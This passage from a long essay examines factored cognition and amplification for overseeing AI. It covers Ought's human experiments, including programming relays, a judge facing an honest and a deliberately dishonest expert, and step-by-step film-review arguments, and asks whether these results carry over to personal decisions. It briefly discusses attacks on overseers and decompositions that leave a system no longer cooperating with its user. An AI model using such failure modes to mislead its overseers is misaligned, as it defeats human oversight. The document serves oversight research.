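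With so few possible inputs, a lookup table could replace the overseer. But one person filling in 200,000 entries a year would need 500 years to complete a table of 10⁸ entries, so many people would have to share the work and follow the same rules. This would make them interchangeable in the way trained workers are.

The restriction also takes away abilities. Christiano accepts that translation will suffer if no overseer sees a whole French sentence. After enough splitting, the system may know no French at all and can only suggest using a dictionary. He calls the result an "impoverished overseer" and hopes it can compensate by drawing on outside information, including human expertise. Like fluency in a language, a principal's sense of what matters in their own life may be something they can apply to a whole decision but can't break into parts. If so, putting the principal at every position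 in a low-bandwidth tree would waste much of what they know. They might contribute more from outside the tree, as someone the overseers can consult.

The security argument is hard to apply to one particular person. Christiano says the simplest successful attack will vary from human to human, so he bases his estimate on a thoughtful futurist or AI researcher who has been briefed on every known issue. Most principals have had no such briefing, and designers would have to repeat the search for attacks on each of them.

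Personal questions raise another difficulty. An obvious way for strangers to split a personal question is to ask "What does the user want?" and then "What behavior is best according to those values?" Christiano uses this pair to show how innocuous steps can accidentally produce a system that no longer cooperates with its user. Saunders explains that the resulting action is optimised for an approximate model of the user's values, which may be wrong. Suppose the first overseer reports that the user wants to be rid of glasses but doesn't mention that they dread operations. The second overseer will recommend surgery and has no reason to go back and check.

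### The price of the principal's time

Splitting a question increases the total time needed to answer it. Ought found that reading comprehension questions from the SAT, an American college entrance test, took at least one to two hours in factored form, compared with 5 to 10 minutes for one person. A principal who filled every position in the tree would spend far longer than if they thought the question over themselves. So for questions a person could manage alone, the scheme saves the principal time only if someone else, or a machine, does most of the work.

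Training takes even more time. Christiano and colleagues called on H between 6,000 and 24,000 times per task, using simple tasks and a program in H's place. Ought assumed that a person would take at most a few minutes to choose one action. At two minutes each, that would take 200 to 800 hours. A hundred hired workers could do this in two to eight hours each, while the principal would need 5 to 20 full working weeks. Christiano and colleagues expect realistic tasks to require many more examples.

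Hired time can also be very cheap, but only because the workers are so badly paid. *Quantifying and Avoiding Unfair Qualification Labour in Crowdsourcing* (2021) cites a 2018 study that put the median wage on Mechanical Turk at $2.54 an hour, far below the US federal minimum. At that rate, 800 hours would cost about $2,000.

The cost argument assumes less about the overseers than the other arguments do. They don't have to think alike, as long as whoever is free can do the next piece of work well enough. Ought recognised that real workers differ in background knowledge, motivation and ability, but it did not list differences in values. It suggested evaluating some contributions in depth and learning to predict the results of those evaluations from signals that are easier to collect. The cost argument is also the weakest of the arguments if the overseer has to be one particular person, because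 nobody else can supply more of that person's time. At most, the principal can answer a few questions and leave the rest to others.

In an essay on turning a user's preferences into a reward for an AI system, Christiano suggested imagining the overseer as the user or, "more realistically", as a team of engineers or researchers trying to express the user's preferences. He was writing about rewards, not HCH trees. A team might know its user well, but the preferences would still reach the system through the team's understanding of them.

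If the same system serves many users, the team also has to decide how much each user's interests count. Christiano suggested measuring the importance of decisions against a fixed yardstick, such as the value of adding a dollar to the user's bank account. He noted that the choice of yardstick affects how the system weighs one user against another. An extra dollar usually matters less to a rich user than to a poor one, so the rich user would put a higher dollar value on an equally important decision, and a system that measured importance in dollars would give that decision more weight.

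## What did Ought's experiments with contractors do and find?

In 2018 and 2019, Ought tested factored cognition on people, first with volunteers and later with paid contractors. The tasks were programming puzzles, reading comprehension and claims about film reviews, all with checkable answers, so Ought could count mistakes. These tasks also removed the most obvious reason for two overseers to differ, because the answers didn't depend on personal circumstances such as an overseer's savings or eyesight.

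### Programming in relay

From September to November 2018, Ben Goldhaber ran an experiment called Relay for Ought, in which programmers took turns working on the same problem. The problems came from Project Euler, a website of puzzles that need both some mathematics and a working program. A simple one is to count the ways to write one hundred as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. The first player read the problem, made notes in a shared document and wrote code in a shared editor. After ten minutes, a new player who had seen none of this took over the notes and the code. The relay ended when somebody computed the right answer, which the website could confirm. A player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes.

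Ought reported that 98 people signed up and made 281 attempts at 40 problems, working for about 47 hours and solving four. (A later count gave 103 volunteers and 48 hours, with the same four successes.) The average problem received seven turns, or 70 minutes, which is within the range for one person working alone, so many relays may have stopped too early. But the longest relay, with 41 players and almost seven hours of work, also failed. One line of its code mishandled the first digit of a number, and no player had fixed it by the end. On another problem, 13 attempts produced an answer that was off by only 0.00000001.

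Every handover in a relay replaces one overseer with another, so Relay was a demanding test of whether players were interchangeable. Ought found that their skill varied widely and that some could not have solved these problems even by working alone. Without a comparison group of solo players, it was hard to tell whether a relay had failed because the work was split up or because of the particular people who had taken a turn. Players also had little reason to trust code written by strangers, who sometimes introduced bugs. Most needed several attempts before they learned to make the next person's work easier instead of trying to get as far as possible themselves. Ought responded by running relays in small teams.

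One player recalled making the most progress when the notes listed a clear next step, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Almost any competent programmer could do that in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the problem. At other times the player opened a ten-page document with no obvious next step, and a few times reading took up the whole turn.

John Wentworth passed on a harsher account from a participant, who said the notes were mostly useless and people kept repeating one another's work until one person ignored the notes and solved the whole problem in a single turn. Supposedly it was usually the same person. Wentworth was unsure of some details, but if the account is accurate, a relay succeeded when it happened to include the right player. Before anyone played, Rohin Shah had similarly predicted that a fifth player might well work out the answer and disregard the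 first four. Shah was nonetheless more hopeful than Wentworth about AI systems, partly because a trained model has to learn how to collaborate only once and can then do so at every position, whereas a group of people has to teach each member.

### Volunteers who knew the theory

In late 2018, Ought also ran seven one-hour sessions on Mosaic, its web app for arranging questions in a tree. Each had seven to ten participants from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and similar organisations. According to Stuhlmüller, people in Ought's early experiments knew the research behind them, including how amplification works and what problem it is meant to solve. They had far more in common than randomly hired workers would.

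They worked mostly on SAT reading comprehension questions, usually with 90 seconds for each workspace. Even this group had not settled some basic rules, such as whether a participant who received a subquestion with a time budget should use all of it or return whatever part seemed unlikely to help. Ought collected proposed norms in a shared document, but participants did not yet follow them consistently. If one person uses the whole budget and another returns half, swapping them changes how much work the rest of the tree can do, even if both read equally well.

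Most of the questions participants attempted remained unsolved after an hour. Ought was still confident that the same people could learn to solve such questions reliably with more practice and time, and it decided it wanted a group whose members mostly stayed the same. It also introduced "oracles", participants with full background information and unlimited budgets. They answered the subquestions that would reveal least about whether splitting questions works, leaving the rest to everyone else. This saved time, but it meant some positions in the tree now needed a particular kind of person.

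### Music reviews and a dishonest expert

In 2019 Ought moved to paid contractors and to factored evaluation. By October, more than 60 participants were working a combined total of over 150 hours a week. Ought advertised pay of $25 an hour, about ten times the median wage on Mechanical Turk in the 2018 study mentioned earlier. Applicants had to pass a test and then received paid training. Ought hoped they would stay for at least a few months, because the work took time to learn well. These contractors were closer to Saunders's Bob with his manual than to a Bob who has just taken a small online job.

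The root question was what a reviewer for Pitchfork, an online music magazine, thought of an album. A judge had to choose between two answers but could read at most 650 characters, or roughly 110 words, so never saw the whole review. Two experts could read all of it. One was honest, and the other tried to get the judge to accept a wrong but plausible answer. The judge did not know which was which and could ask them up to six questions before deciding. The experts could argue however they liked, but they could not lie about a quotation or where it appeared in the review.

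As always in factored evaluation, each question from the judge started a smaller contest with a different judge. If every judge asked all six questions, the three levels of the tree below the root would contain 6 + 36 + 216 = 258 subquestions.

Ought described one extreme case that ran for more than two months. Judges asked 42 subquestions, and 22 people worked through 195 assignments, but nobody reached a decision on the root question. Each person handled about nine assignments in this tree on average, although the method depends on people knowing little beyond their own piece of the problem. Ought then changed the rules so that the two experts agreed on a single path to explore and each conceded the rest. Exploring one path takes far less work than exploring a tree, but it also means that one mistaken judge on that path can decide the outcome.

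Ought had expected good strategies to develop by themselves once people had rules, feedback and a reason to win. Participants did invent some tactics, but many of these suited only Pitchfork reviews or the details of the game. The more promising ideas included:

- splitting each answer into separate claims and asking the experts for evidence on every one;
- asking the experts how probable it was that each answer was better, and which parts of it might mislead;
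- always asking the experts how the judge should go about choosing between the answers, and then doing as they advise;
- having both experts write out a complete argument in a standard format before the judging began.

Ought considered none of them sufficient. Given the same two answers, judges using different strategies would ask different questions, and everything below those questions in the tree would differ too. So until everyone follows the same strategy, replacing a judge near the root can change most of the tree. Ought concluded that developing good strategies required a few people working with full concentration, preferably people who knew some probability and logic. Its own staff would write the strategies, and the contractors would carry them out. This was close to the arrangement Saunders had described, in which Alice's team designs the method and Bob applies it.

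Even with a good strategy, participants will sometimes misread a question or pick the wrong answer by accident, and Ought did not want the malicious expert to win because of such slips. It therefore used ensembling, giving the same subtask to several people and taking a vote. The gain can be large when many judgements depend on one another. Suppose a result requires five correct decisions in a row and each judge is right 90% of the time. With one judge per decision, all five are right 59% of the time. Taking the majority vote of three judges raises the accuracy of each decision to 97.2%, and the chance that all five are right to about 87%.

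That calculation holds only if the judges' mistakes are independent, which is doubtful when an expert is trying to deceive them. A well-made misleading answer may fool all three. As of October 2019, Ought had not yet shown that the method worked reliably even on music reviews.

### Arguments about films

The next experiment had no live questioning. The experts prepared their arguments in advance, and each judge assessed one step of an argument without seeing the other steps. Ought published the results in January 2020 as *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*.

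An expert read a randomly chosen review by the film critic Roger Ebert and wrote a root claim about it that was at least 90% likely to be true or at least 90% likely to be false. The expert then built the best case for the claim from subclaims, each supported by quotations. A second expert who had also read the review added quotations intended to rebut each step. In one of Ought's examples, slightly simplified, the root claim was that the reviewer was glad that a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. It had four subclaims:

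- The reviewer emphasises the film's political statements about Chinese history.
- The reviewer emphasises its criticism of Chinese Communism.
- The reviewer describes its politically charged reception.
- The reviewer is excited that the film is spreading despite the ban.

Some judges saw the root claim with the subclaims and any rebuttals, and estimated how likely the root claim was if all the subclaims were true. Others saw one subclaim with its quotations and estimated how likely the subclaim was given the quotations. Ought called this structure a depth-2 tree. It also made a depth-1 version of each argument, with quotations attached directly to the root claim, and a depth-0 version with only the claim.

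The experts built 51 trees. Ought analysed the 49 that had at least four judgments on every step. Of these, 24 had true root claims and 25 had false ones. The judges made 2,722 judgments in total, including 1,552 on the 207 steps of the depth-2 trees, an average of about 7.5 per step.

To turn these estimates into a verdict, Ought chose a percentile and a threshold. If four judges give a step 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, the 25th percentile of their judgments is 17.5%, found by interpolating between the two lowest. A step passes if the chosen percentile exceeds the threshold, and a claim counts as true only if every step passes. With Q(s) for the chosen percentile of the judgments on step s, and t for the threshold, the rule is:

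accept the root claim if the smallest Q(s) in the tree is greater than t.

An argument is therefore only as good as its weakest step. This makes sense when every step is necessary, but it also means that one misjudged step can cause a true claim to be rejected.

Ought scored the verdicts on precision (the share of accepted claims that are true), recall (the share of true claims that the judges accept), and accuracy (the share of all verdicts that are right). Ought cared most about precision because it most wanted to avoid accepting false claims. The settings that gave the highest recall while keeping precision above 80% were the 1st percentile and a threshold of 23%. With these settings, 10 of the 24 true claims and one of the 25 false ones were accepted using the depth-2 trees. Precision was 0.91 (10/11), recall was 0.42 (10/24), and accuracy was 0.69 (34/49). Rejecting every claim would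 have given an accuracy of 0.51.

Other settings gave different results on the same judgments:

| Percentile | Threshold | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 23% | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| 1st | 29% | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| 25th | 50% | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 50th | 75% | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

The arguments helped. Judges who saw only the claim guessed correctly for 20 of the 51 trees, no better than chance, and their median estimate was 50% for both true and false claims. But Ought chose the best settings after seeing the data, so 0.69 probably overstates how well those settings would do on new reviews. Only 11 claims passed at those settings, and one more false claim passing would have lowered precision to 0.83. Ought's own staff also wrote the claims, with instructions to choose ones that suited depth-2 trees.

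The experiment gives even less support to the idea that further splitting improves judgement. With their own fitted settings, the depth-1 trees reached an accuracy of 0.65, and Ought could not say whether this differed significantly from 0.69. Some depth-2 judges could also read up to 600 characters of text, compared with 400.

### How far judges disagreed on the same step

Ought expected ensembling to smooth out occasional errors, but found that judges who saw the same claim and evidence often gave very different probabilities. Nearly all judges gave high probabilities to a few true claims, but they did not agree as closely on any false claim. This is direct evidence against treating these individual judges as interchangeable, though they were assessing claims about a short text rather than answering personal questions.

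The judges tended to believe what they read. For most steps, their average estimate was above 50% even when the expert had written the claim to be false. They might still have been interchangeable as a pool if their errors had cancelled out, but adding more judges of the same kind would not have corrected this shared tendency. The tendency also seems to have varied between steps. If it had been equally strong for every step, a higher threshold could have compensated, but requiring a median judgment of 75% still gave a precision of only 0.60.

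The setting that worked best made little use of the pool. With seven or eight judgments, the 1st percentile is almost exactly the lowest one, so a step passed only if its most sceptical judge thought it had a reasonable chance of being right, which in effect gave each judge a veto. A depth-2 tree received about 32 judgments on average. If each judgment had an independent 2% chance of mistakenly vetoing a sound step, about 48% of true claims would fail for that reason alone.

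Under this rule, unlike with averaging, each extra judge adds another chance of a veto, so both true and false claims become harder to accept. The number of judges varied from step to step in Ought's data, so some steps were easier to veto than others, and whether a claim passed could depend on who was available.

The spread of judgments could have several causes, and these have different consequences for swapping. Suppose judge j's estimate for step s is

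y(s, j) = m(s) + b(j) + r(s, j) + e.

Here m(s) is the average view of the step, b(j) is how trusting judge j is in general, r(s, j) is that judge's settled reading of this step, and e is a slip the judge might not repeat on another day. If these parts vary independently, the expected squared difference between two judges on the same step is twice the sum of the variances of b, r and e. If only e varies, the judges are careless but interchangeable, and several together will do better than one. If b or r varies, changing the judge changes the standard or the reading.

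Carelessness mainly affects e. Skill can affect any term in the formula, because a weak judge may slip more often, trust too readily or consistently miss a certain kind of flaw. Reading style affects b and r, because one person may use 90% where another uses 70% for the same confidence, and two careful readers may understand an ambiguous phrase differently.

Ought's examples suggest that carelessness was not the whole explanation. One claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the activists "rich kids angry at their parents" and "slumming brats", which could describe teenagers or immature adults, so two attentive judges could reasonably give different answers. The full review made clear that the activists were older, partly by mentioning that one was a college graduate. No short quotation conveyed this, so splitting the task withheld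 the context that would have settled the question. Ought described such claims as more than 60% likely given the quotation alone and less than 10% likely given the whole review.

The same thing happened with true claims. In one review on Ebert's site, the reviewer conveyed approval of a film through a long paragraph about the heroine's bad luck, from a racist at the nursing home where she works to a stranger who spoils the plot of her book. Hardly any single sentence shows that the reviewer liked the film. Of the 12 true claims that failed with the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%, Ought attributed six partly to ambiguous or indirect evidence.

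In other cases the judges agreed and were wrong. With the same settings, nine false claims passed, meaning that at every step about three-quarters or more of the judges thought the claim likely. In eight of the nine, judges did not notice that key evidence was missing. In the example about the ban in China, the reviewer was excited that the film's artistic treatment of history was reaching people, but none of the four subclaims showed that its political statement was what pleased him. The second expert could not point this out, because the rules allowed only quotations as rebuttals. Swapping judges would probably not have exposed these mistakes.

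Some apparent errors may also have been the experts' own. Ought found that the root claim was not necessarily false in three of the nine cases, and that its truth was ambiguous in five of the 12 failures. It recommended having several people review each root claim. The standard for measuring the judges therefore depended partly on which expert had read the review.

Ought took the disagreement among judges as a sign that the task was not clear enough, and suggested starting with something simpler, such as arguments about arithmetic. The instructions changed slightly during the experiment. Many judges also saw more than one step of the same tree. Ought excluded judgments from those who reported that this had influenced them, but others may have been influenced without noticing. Clearer instructions and a larger pool of judges might therefore have reduced the disagreement.

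Ought published every tree and judgment, along with the judges' written explanations. To estimate how trusting or accurate each judge was, an analyst would need to know which judgments came from the same person. To tell a settled reading from a slip, the analyst would also need the same judge to assess the same step twice, preferably after forgetting it, and Ought's published design includes no such repeat. The explanations can help in individual cases. A judge who explains why "kids" suggests teenagers has shown how they read the word, but one who never mentions the rebuttal may have been careless or may not have seen why it mattered.

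### The end of the programme and later tests

*Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (Evans 2020) presented the film results to readers of the forum LessWrong. Wei Dai later asked in a comment whether this was Ought's final update, since the results did not seem very conclusive and he could find nothing more recent. Ought had ended the factored evaluation experiments at the end of 2019. It then built Elicit, first as a tool for forecasters and later as an AI research assistant. Ought's list of announcements, *Updates*, includes no further report on splitting work among human participants.

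Many of the planned tests therefore never appeared. Ought had wanted to fix its settings before collecting data, try trees of depth 5, and eventually evaluate claims about whole collections of books. It had also called comparing depth 1 with greater depths one of the most interesting follow-ups.

In August 2022, Ought's *AMA*, a public question-and-answer session, gave some of the reasons for the change of direction. Choosing the right task had been about as hard as choosing the right method. When an experiment failed, the team often could not tell whether the method did not work or whether a simpler task would have tested it better. The findings "seemed brittle and highly dependent on assumptions about the task". A product with real users gave Ought a better idea of which tasks mattered. Ought (2023) announced that Elicit had become a separate company with $9 million in funding. Most of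 Ought's former staff had moved there, and Ought expected to do very little for the next few years.

Ought began testing decomposition with language models while the contractors were still at work. In 2019 it used GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, to split up questions such as "Which of Ernest Rutherford's schools was founded last?" The system looked up the parts on Google and combined the results, and it answered about 30% of these questions correctly. On estimation problems, such as "How many cells are there in a tiny frog?", the model's steps matched those of humans only 15% of the time. Ought called these results weak evidence that the approach was promising.

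*Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023), a study by Ought's own team, provided stronger evidence. A developer starts with a simple split of the task. To find out what placebo a medical trial used, for example, a model first looks for the most relevant section of the paper and then describes the placebo from it. The developer runs this on papers with known answers, traces each mistake to the step that caused it, and improves that step. If the model keeps choosing the wrong section, the developer might have it first list the experiments in the paper and then consider each one separately. On papers set aside for testing, accuracy rose from 25% to 65% for describing placebos, from 53% to 70% for judging how well participants had kept to a treatment, and from 38% to 69% for answering questions about research papers on language processing.

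These gains support Ought's conclusion from the music reviews that a few people should design the strategy. The contractors had no similar chance to correct a method step by step against known answers. Reppert and colleagues note that splitting the task helped mostly by helping the model use long texts better, so a model that already reads long texts well might gain less. The workflow also needs a developer who has the right answers, and nobody has those for an open-ended question.

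Good answers to subquestions do not guarantee a good answer to the full question. Reppert and colleagues cite work by Press and colleagues, who found that when a model answered every subquestion correctly, it still got the full question wrong about 40% of the time. Having the model ask and answer follow-up questions lowered that rate.

Later language-model systems provide stronger evidence for splitting tasks than Ought's human trials did, and the recursive models of 2026 described earlier extend it to much longer problems. But these systems use the same model at every node, so they don't test what happens when one person replaces another. Shi and colleagues used people in 2026, but a model had already split the tasks and answered the parts it was confident about, so their raters worked under very different conditions from Ought's judges.

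## Do Ought's results carry over to personal decisions?

Personal questions were among the first Ought hoped to answer, before it hired anyone to judge music or film reviews. Ought's *Dialog Markets*, an early plan for a paid crowd that would help people think, gives the examples "How can I find a boyfriend?" and "How can I find a better job?", alongside larger questions about global warming and nuclear weapons. The person asking would open a mobile app and seem to be chatting with one very helpful partner, while paid contributors and computer programs worked out each reply.

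### A crowd that could question the asker

The contributors would share the workspace from Stuhlmüller's 2017 plan, an outline of notes about the asker and the question that people and programs could edit. If a contributor adds the note "@alice What is your name?", the app sends Alice the question and files her reply underneath it. Alice doesn't see most of the other edits. Stuhlmüller compared the workspace to the notes a doctor or lawyer keeps about a client. A beginner's notes would be haphazard, but after many similar conversations the beginner would have templates and checklists. Contributors could use the same checklists for anyone and fill them in with facts from Alice.

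In the Dialog Markets plan, contributors could read the whole workspace, whereas Ought's later experiments deliberately showed each worker only a fragment. Ought expected the same people to make several edits in a row because getting to know a new conversation takes time. Strangers would therefore learn a lot about the asker, so Ought thought they might have to sign a confidentiality agreement.

The asker would also pledge money, which the system would divide among contributors according to how much they had helped. Judging a small edit can cost more than the edit is worth, so Ought's *Markets for microtasks with uncertain rewards* suggests evaluating only a random sample. If the system evaluates one edit in ten, it pays $20 for an evaluated edit worth $2 and nothing for the edits it skips. Contributors then receive the right amount on average, although individual payments vary widely.

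Even a payer with plenty of time may struggle to say what an edit was worth. Ought's answer was to ask the payer several easier questions, such as which edits helped most and how much worse off they would have been without a given edit, and to infer a value from the replies. The asker would thus supply the question, the facts about their life and at least part of the standard for success. Ought also considered letting the crowd work out the payments, which would again have left strangers to estimate what an edit was worth to somebody else.

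Other researchers had already built a similar system, *Chorus*, in which a crowd of online workers jointly chooses each reply in a conversation. A shared history keeps the conversation consistent as workers come and go. *Is there anything else I can help you with?* (2017) describes Chorus's deployment with real users. Workers can replace one another in the middle of a conversation, although a consistent conversation can still contain bad advice.

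### Preference questions left for later

By June 2019, when Stuhlmüller gave his talk on delegating open-ended work, Ought's experiments no longer included the asker. Ought still held that an ideal answer about eye surgery would take the asker's preferences into account. But Stuhlmüller said such questions were a challenging place to start, so Ought had looked for the one critical feature of the real situation that an experiment should reproduce, and chose the gap in knowledge between the person asking and the experts.

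In the talk's example, the experts had read a Wikipedia article about Project Habakkuk, a British plan in the Second World War to build an aircraft carrier from ice and wood pulp. A judge who had not read the article had to decide whether the plan could have worked. Ought chose questions with right and wrong answers for simplicity and left preference questions for later. Stuhlmüller mentioned interactive question-answering as one way to make the questions more subjective, which might have brought the asker back into the process.

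Ought had only about six months to take up preference questions before it ended the experiments. Its two reports on experiments from that period cover the music and film reviews, and no later title in Ought's list of updates mentions an experiment on preference questions. Ought may have tried some informally without publishing the results.

Ought kept its aim of helping people with personal questions. In October 2019, it still listed "What career should I pursue?" among the questions it wanted AI to help with. When Ought (2020) announced $3.8 million in donations the following February, it again spoke of helping individuals with "life's messy but important questions". Its examples included whether to buy a house or pay off student loans, and whether eating a lot of bread is really so bad. It noted that people often answer such questions by thinking about their values, gathering evidence,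 weighing it and comparing plans. It most wanted machines to search through plans, collect evidence and make forecasts, and its examples of such work did not include thinking about values.

An earlier project came closer to testing preferences, although it did not split questions among workers. For *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (2018), Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues collected quick guesses and slower judgments from the same people and trained models to predict the slower ones. In the two main tasks, people estimated numbers and judged whether political statements were true. A third task asked researchers "How useful is this paper for your research?", a personal question because the right answer depends on the researcher. According to Ought's web page for the project, *Predicting Slow Judgments*, predicting the answer requires understanding both the paper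 and the person, who may prefer detailed proofs or explanations in words. Too few volunteers took part in this task for the team to report results.

On the estimation task, one of the best predictors pooled everyone's answers to a question and ignored who was answering. Its mean squared error was 0.098, compared with 0.138 for always guessing 50%. This is only weak evidence that people are interchangeable, because half the participants answered five questions or fewer, and Evans and colleagues could not separate real differences between people from noise. Everyone was also trying to estimate the same true answer, which would not be the case when researchers rate papers for their own use.

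The project did offer a way to define success when no answer is true for everybody. *Predicting Slow Judgment*, Evans's slides about the project, set the target as a particular person's judgment after long thought and research. A model predicting Alice's judgment may learn from Bob's answers, but only Alice's considered judgment counts as correct. Evans chose this target over the truth of the statement being judged because the team was ultimately interested in judgments that depend on preferences.

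Ought put the project on hold in 2018 after it had taken about 400 hours of Stuhlmüller's time for little scientific gain. Ought (2018) warned that lessons from substitute tasks, such as estimation, might not generalise to the setting it cared about most. The same warning applies to using film reviews as a substitute for decisions about surgery. In 2022, Ought thought the findings from its factored cognition experiments were unlikely to hold up in real use.

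### Judging a text and advising a person

In the review experiments, quotations were a check on the experts because the text didn't change. A person considering eye surgery, however, might say on Monday that the cost doesn't matter and on Friday that it does. Both quotations would be accurate, but neither would settle how much the cost matters. Claims about the principal are therefore harder to check than claims about a review. Workers can still answer subquestions about clinical trials or clinic prices by quoting a document, so Ought's results should carry over best to those parts of the tree.

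A person also has an advantage over a text because they can answer questions. When Ought's judges considered the film banned in China, nobody could ask the reviewer what exactly had pleased him about its spread. Overseers can ask a principal that kind of question if the scheme allows it.

Access to the evidence differs too. Both of Ought's experts had read the whole review, so if one misrepresented it, the other knew and could look for a passage to prove it. Suppose an expert on eye surgery claims that the principal would be miserable if their night vision got worse. An opposing expert may know how often night vision gets worse, but not how this person would feel about it. In a personal decision, the experts still know more about the subject than the judge does, as they did in Ought's experiments, but the principal knows more about their own life than any expert does.

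This makes the task harder if strangers occupy every position, because nobody in the tree has the principal's knowledge. If the principal judges the root question, the task may be easier than the one Ought set, because Ought's judges knew nothing about the review except what the experts showed them. But the principal's knowledge is also incomplete. For example, someone who has worn glasses since the age of six can only guess what life without them would be like.

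Ought could count mistakes and tune its voting rule because an expert was at least 90% sure whether each claim was true. The contests between experts also needed a known right answer. Stuhlmüller explained that the dishonest expert had to write an answer that seemed plausible but was clearly wrong to anyone who had read the full article. When a particular person asks whether to have surgery, nobody can write an answer that is wrong in this sense unless a medical fact rules surgery out.

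Without a label, advice is harder to test and a voting rule is harder to tune, but the advice itself is no worse. Ought's labels were themselves one reader's considered opinion, much like Evans's target, so the two cases differ less than they seem to. The important difference is that no one else can check the principal's view of their own life in the way a second reader can check the first reader's view of a review.

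Ought's judges also had nothing at stake in whether a critic had liked a film. A principal has to live with the result, which could improve or worsen their judgement. They have good reason to read carefully and ask one more question, but they may also reject a sound argument because they dislike its conclusion. They may keep embarrassing facts from strangers, even those who have signed a confidentiality agreement. Having a stake therefore makes judging a personal question different but not clearly harder, though mistakes do more harm.

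These differences make Ought's discouraging findings a better guide to personal decisions than its encouraging ones, as long as strangers do the judging. People who disagree about a few lines from a film review will probably also disagree about a few lines describing a person. Judges who didn't notice that an argument about a film lacked key evidence would have at least as much trouble noticing that an argument about surgery left out something important about a stranger. But the accuracy figures for film reviews can't serve as estimates for surgery. We also can't infer much from the findings about a tree with the principal at the root, because Ought reported no experiment in which the judge had private knowledge that the experts lacked.

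### An experiment with real decisions

Researchers could test this by recruiting people who are about to make the same kind of decision. Whether to have laser eye surgery would be a suitable one if a surgeon had already confirmed that each participant was eligible, so that medical facts alone would not settle it. The decisions should be real, because someone who only imagines a decision has nothing at stake and cannot report later how it turned out.

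Every case would use the eye surgery tree, with paid workers looking up the trials, prices and patients' experiences. The researchers would vary who fills two positions: the one that lists the factors to consider, and the one that weighs the comparison and recommends an answer. Assigning each position at random to the principal or to a stranger gives four groups:

| Who lists the factors | Who weighs them | What the group tests |
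|---|---|---|
| Stranger | Stranger | Advice made entirely by strangers |
| Principal | Stranger | Whether the principal's list of concerns is enough |
| Stranger | Principal | Whether the principal can work from a stranger's list |
| Principal | Principal | The principal in both positions |

The "oracles" in Ought's early sessions are a precedent for reserving some positions for particular people. The strangers in every group should receive the same short statement from the principal, since varying what they know would make it a different experiment. Participants would be free to ignore the recommendation.

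In the cases where strangers do the weighing, several of them should answer independently. A few weeks later, some of them should answer the same case again, and so should the principal, privately and outside the tree. The researchers could then compare how often principals repeat their own answer, how often two strangers agree about the same case, and how often a stranger agrees with the principal. If these rates were 85%, 90% and 62%, the strangers would be nearly interchangeable with one another but not with the principal. If strangers instead agreed with principals about 85% of the time, swapping them in at this position would do little harm. If all three rates were near 60%, the question was probably unclear or people had not made up their minds.

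These rates need a baseline. If 60% of participants want surgery, a stranger who recommends it to everybody will agree with 60% of them while knowing nothing about them. To detect this, the researchers could also compare each stranger's recommendation with the answer of a different, randomly chosen participant. Advice that fits the individual should match that person's answer more often than the other participant's.

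The timing of the principal's own answer also matters. If the researchers record it before the principal sees any advice, a tree that corrects the principal's mistake will appear to have failed. If they record it afterwards, a persuasive but bad recommendation may appear to have succeeded. Recording it at both times would show how many people changed their minds, but not whether they were right to change them.

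The researchers also can't use agreement to compare all four groups, because a principal who does the weighing will tend to agree with the result. They could instead ask every participant, after six months and after two years, whether they would make the same decision again. They could add the kind of questions Ought proposed for valuing small contributions, such as which parts of the advice helped most and how much worse off the participant would have been without them.

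This would take many more cases than the 49 trees in the film analysis. Suppose 70% of people would repeat their decision when the principal does the weighing, compared with 60% when a stranger does. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level, the researchers would need about 350 people in each group, or 700 in all. At two hours of paid work per case and Ought's rate of $25 an hour, this would cost $35,000, not counting the repeated answers. At their October 2019 pace, Ought's contractors could have done the work in a little over nine weeks.

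The later verdict is a weak measure of whether the advice was good, partly because it also depends on luck. Even a sensible decision can lead to a rare complication. Luck should average out across large, randomly assigned groups, but each person still experiences only one of the options. Someone who had the surgery can't compare the result with two more years of wearing glasses. People may also grow to like whatever they chose, in which case all four groups would report similar satisfaction even if some had received much better advice. And if dissatisfied participants are less likely to answer the follow-up questions, every group will look more successful than it was.

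The verdict could also unfairly favour the principal's groups, since people may defend a result because they helped produce it. One remedy is to ask every participant to write a list of factors, tell them that only some lists will be used, and reveal which ones after the final interview. This would not work for the weighing, because participants would recognise their own recommendation.

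## What is lost when overseers do not know the person's circumstances, and can a written profile restore it?

Carla drives a taxi at night and already has dry eyes. She asks whether to have laser eye surgery but mentions neither fact, and every overseer in the tree is a competent stranger who sees one question at a time. Both facts matter because the surgery can make eyes drier and can cause glare around lights in the dark.

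### How a correct answer becomes bad advice

At the bottom of the tree, one overseer reads the most recent clinical trial. Suppose the trial found that dryness usually cleared up within six months, but enrolled only people with healthy eyes. When asked which factors the trial mentions, the overseer replies, "good vision without glasses, short-lived dryness, some glare at night". That is a fair summary for most readers, but the overseer has left out the enrolment rule because, as far as the overseer can tell, it is a detail of how researchers ran the trial and has no bearing on anyone's decision.

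The overseer who compares the options therefore treats dryness as a minor drawback, and the one who decides weighs it against years without glasses and recommends surgery. Each has answered their own question sensibly. To catch the problem, someone would have to know both that Carla has dry eyes and that the trial excluded people with dry eyes. Carla knows the first fact and whoever read the trial knows the second, but no page in the tree contains both.

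Putting Carla at the root may not help. She knows about her eyes, but "short-lived dryness" gives her no reason to suspect that the finding doesn't apply to her. A copy of Carla reading the trial would have been more likely to notice the rule, since it describes her.

*PARSER* (2026) describes a similar problem in a system that uses language models to read long texts. In one case, a lead agent sent questions to subagents that each read one piece of the text. The lead accepted a short, direct and wrong answer, although another subagent had returned evidence against it. It could not check the answer directly because it could not see the passage behind it. The lead made this kind of mistake only occasionally, and in other cases it asked more specific questions before answering.

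*Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a judge misses by not knowing the person. The researchers put 48 questions about health and money to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, without any personal details. Professionals in healthcare and finance wrote profiles of imaginary clients with low, medium or high vulnerability. Another model rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, with and without a profile. For highly vulnerable clients, seeing the profile lowered the rating of the same answers from about 5 ("safe") to about 3 ("somewhat unsafe"). For clients with low vulnerability, the rating stayed the same or rose slightly.

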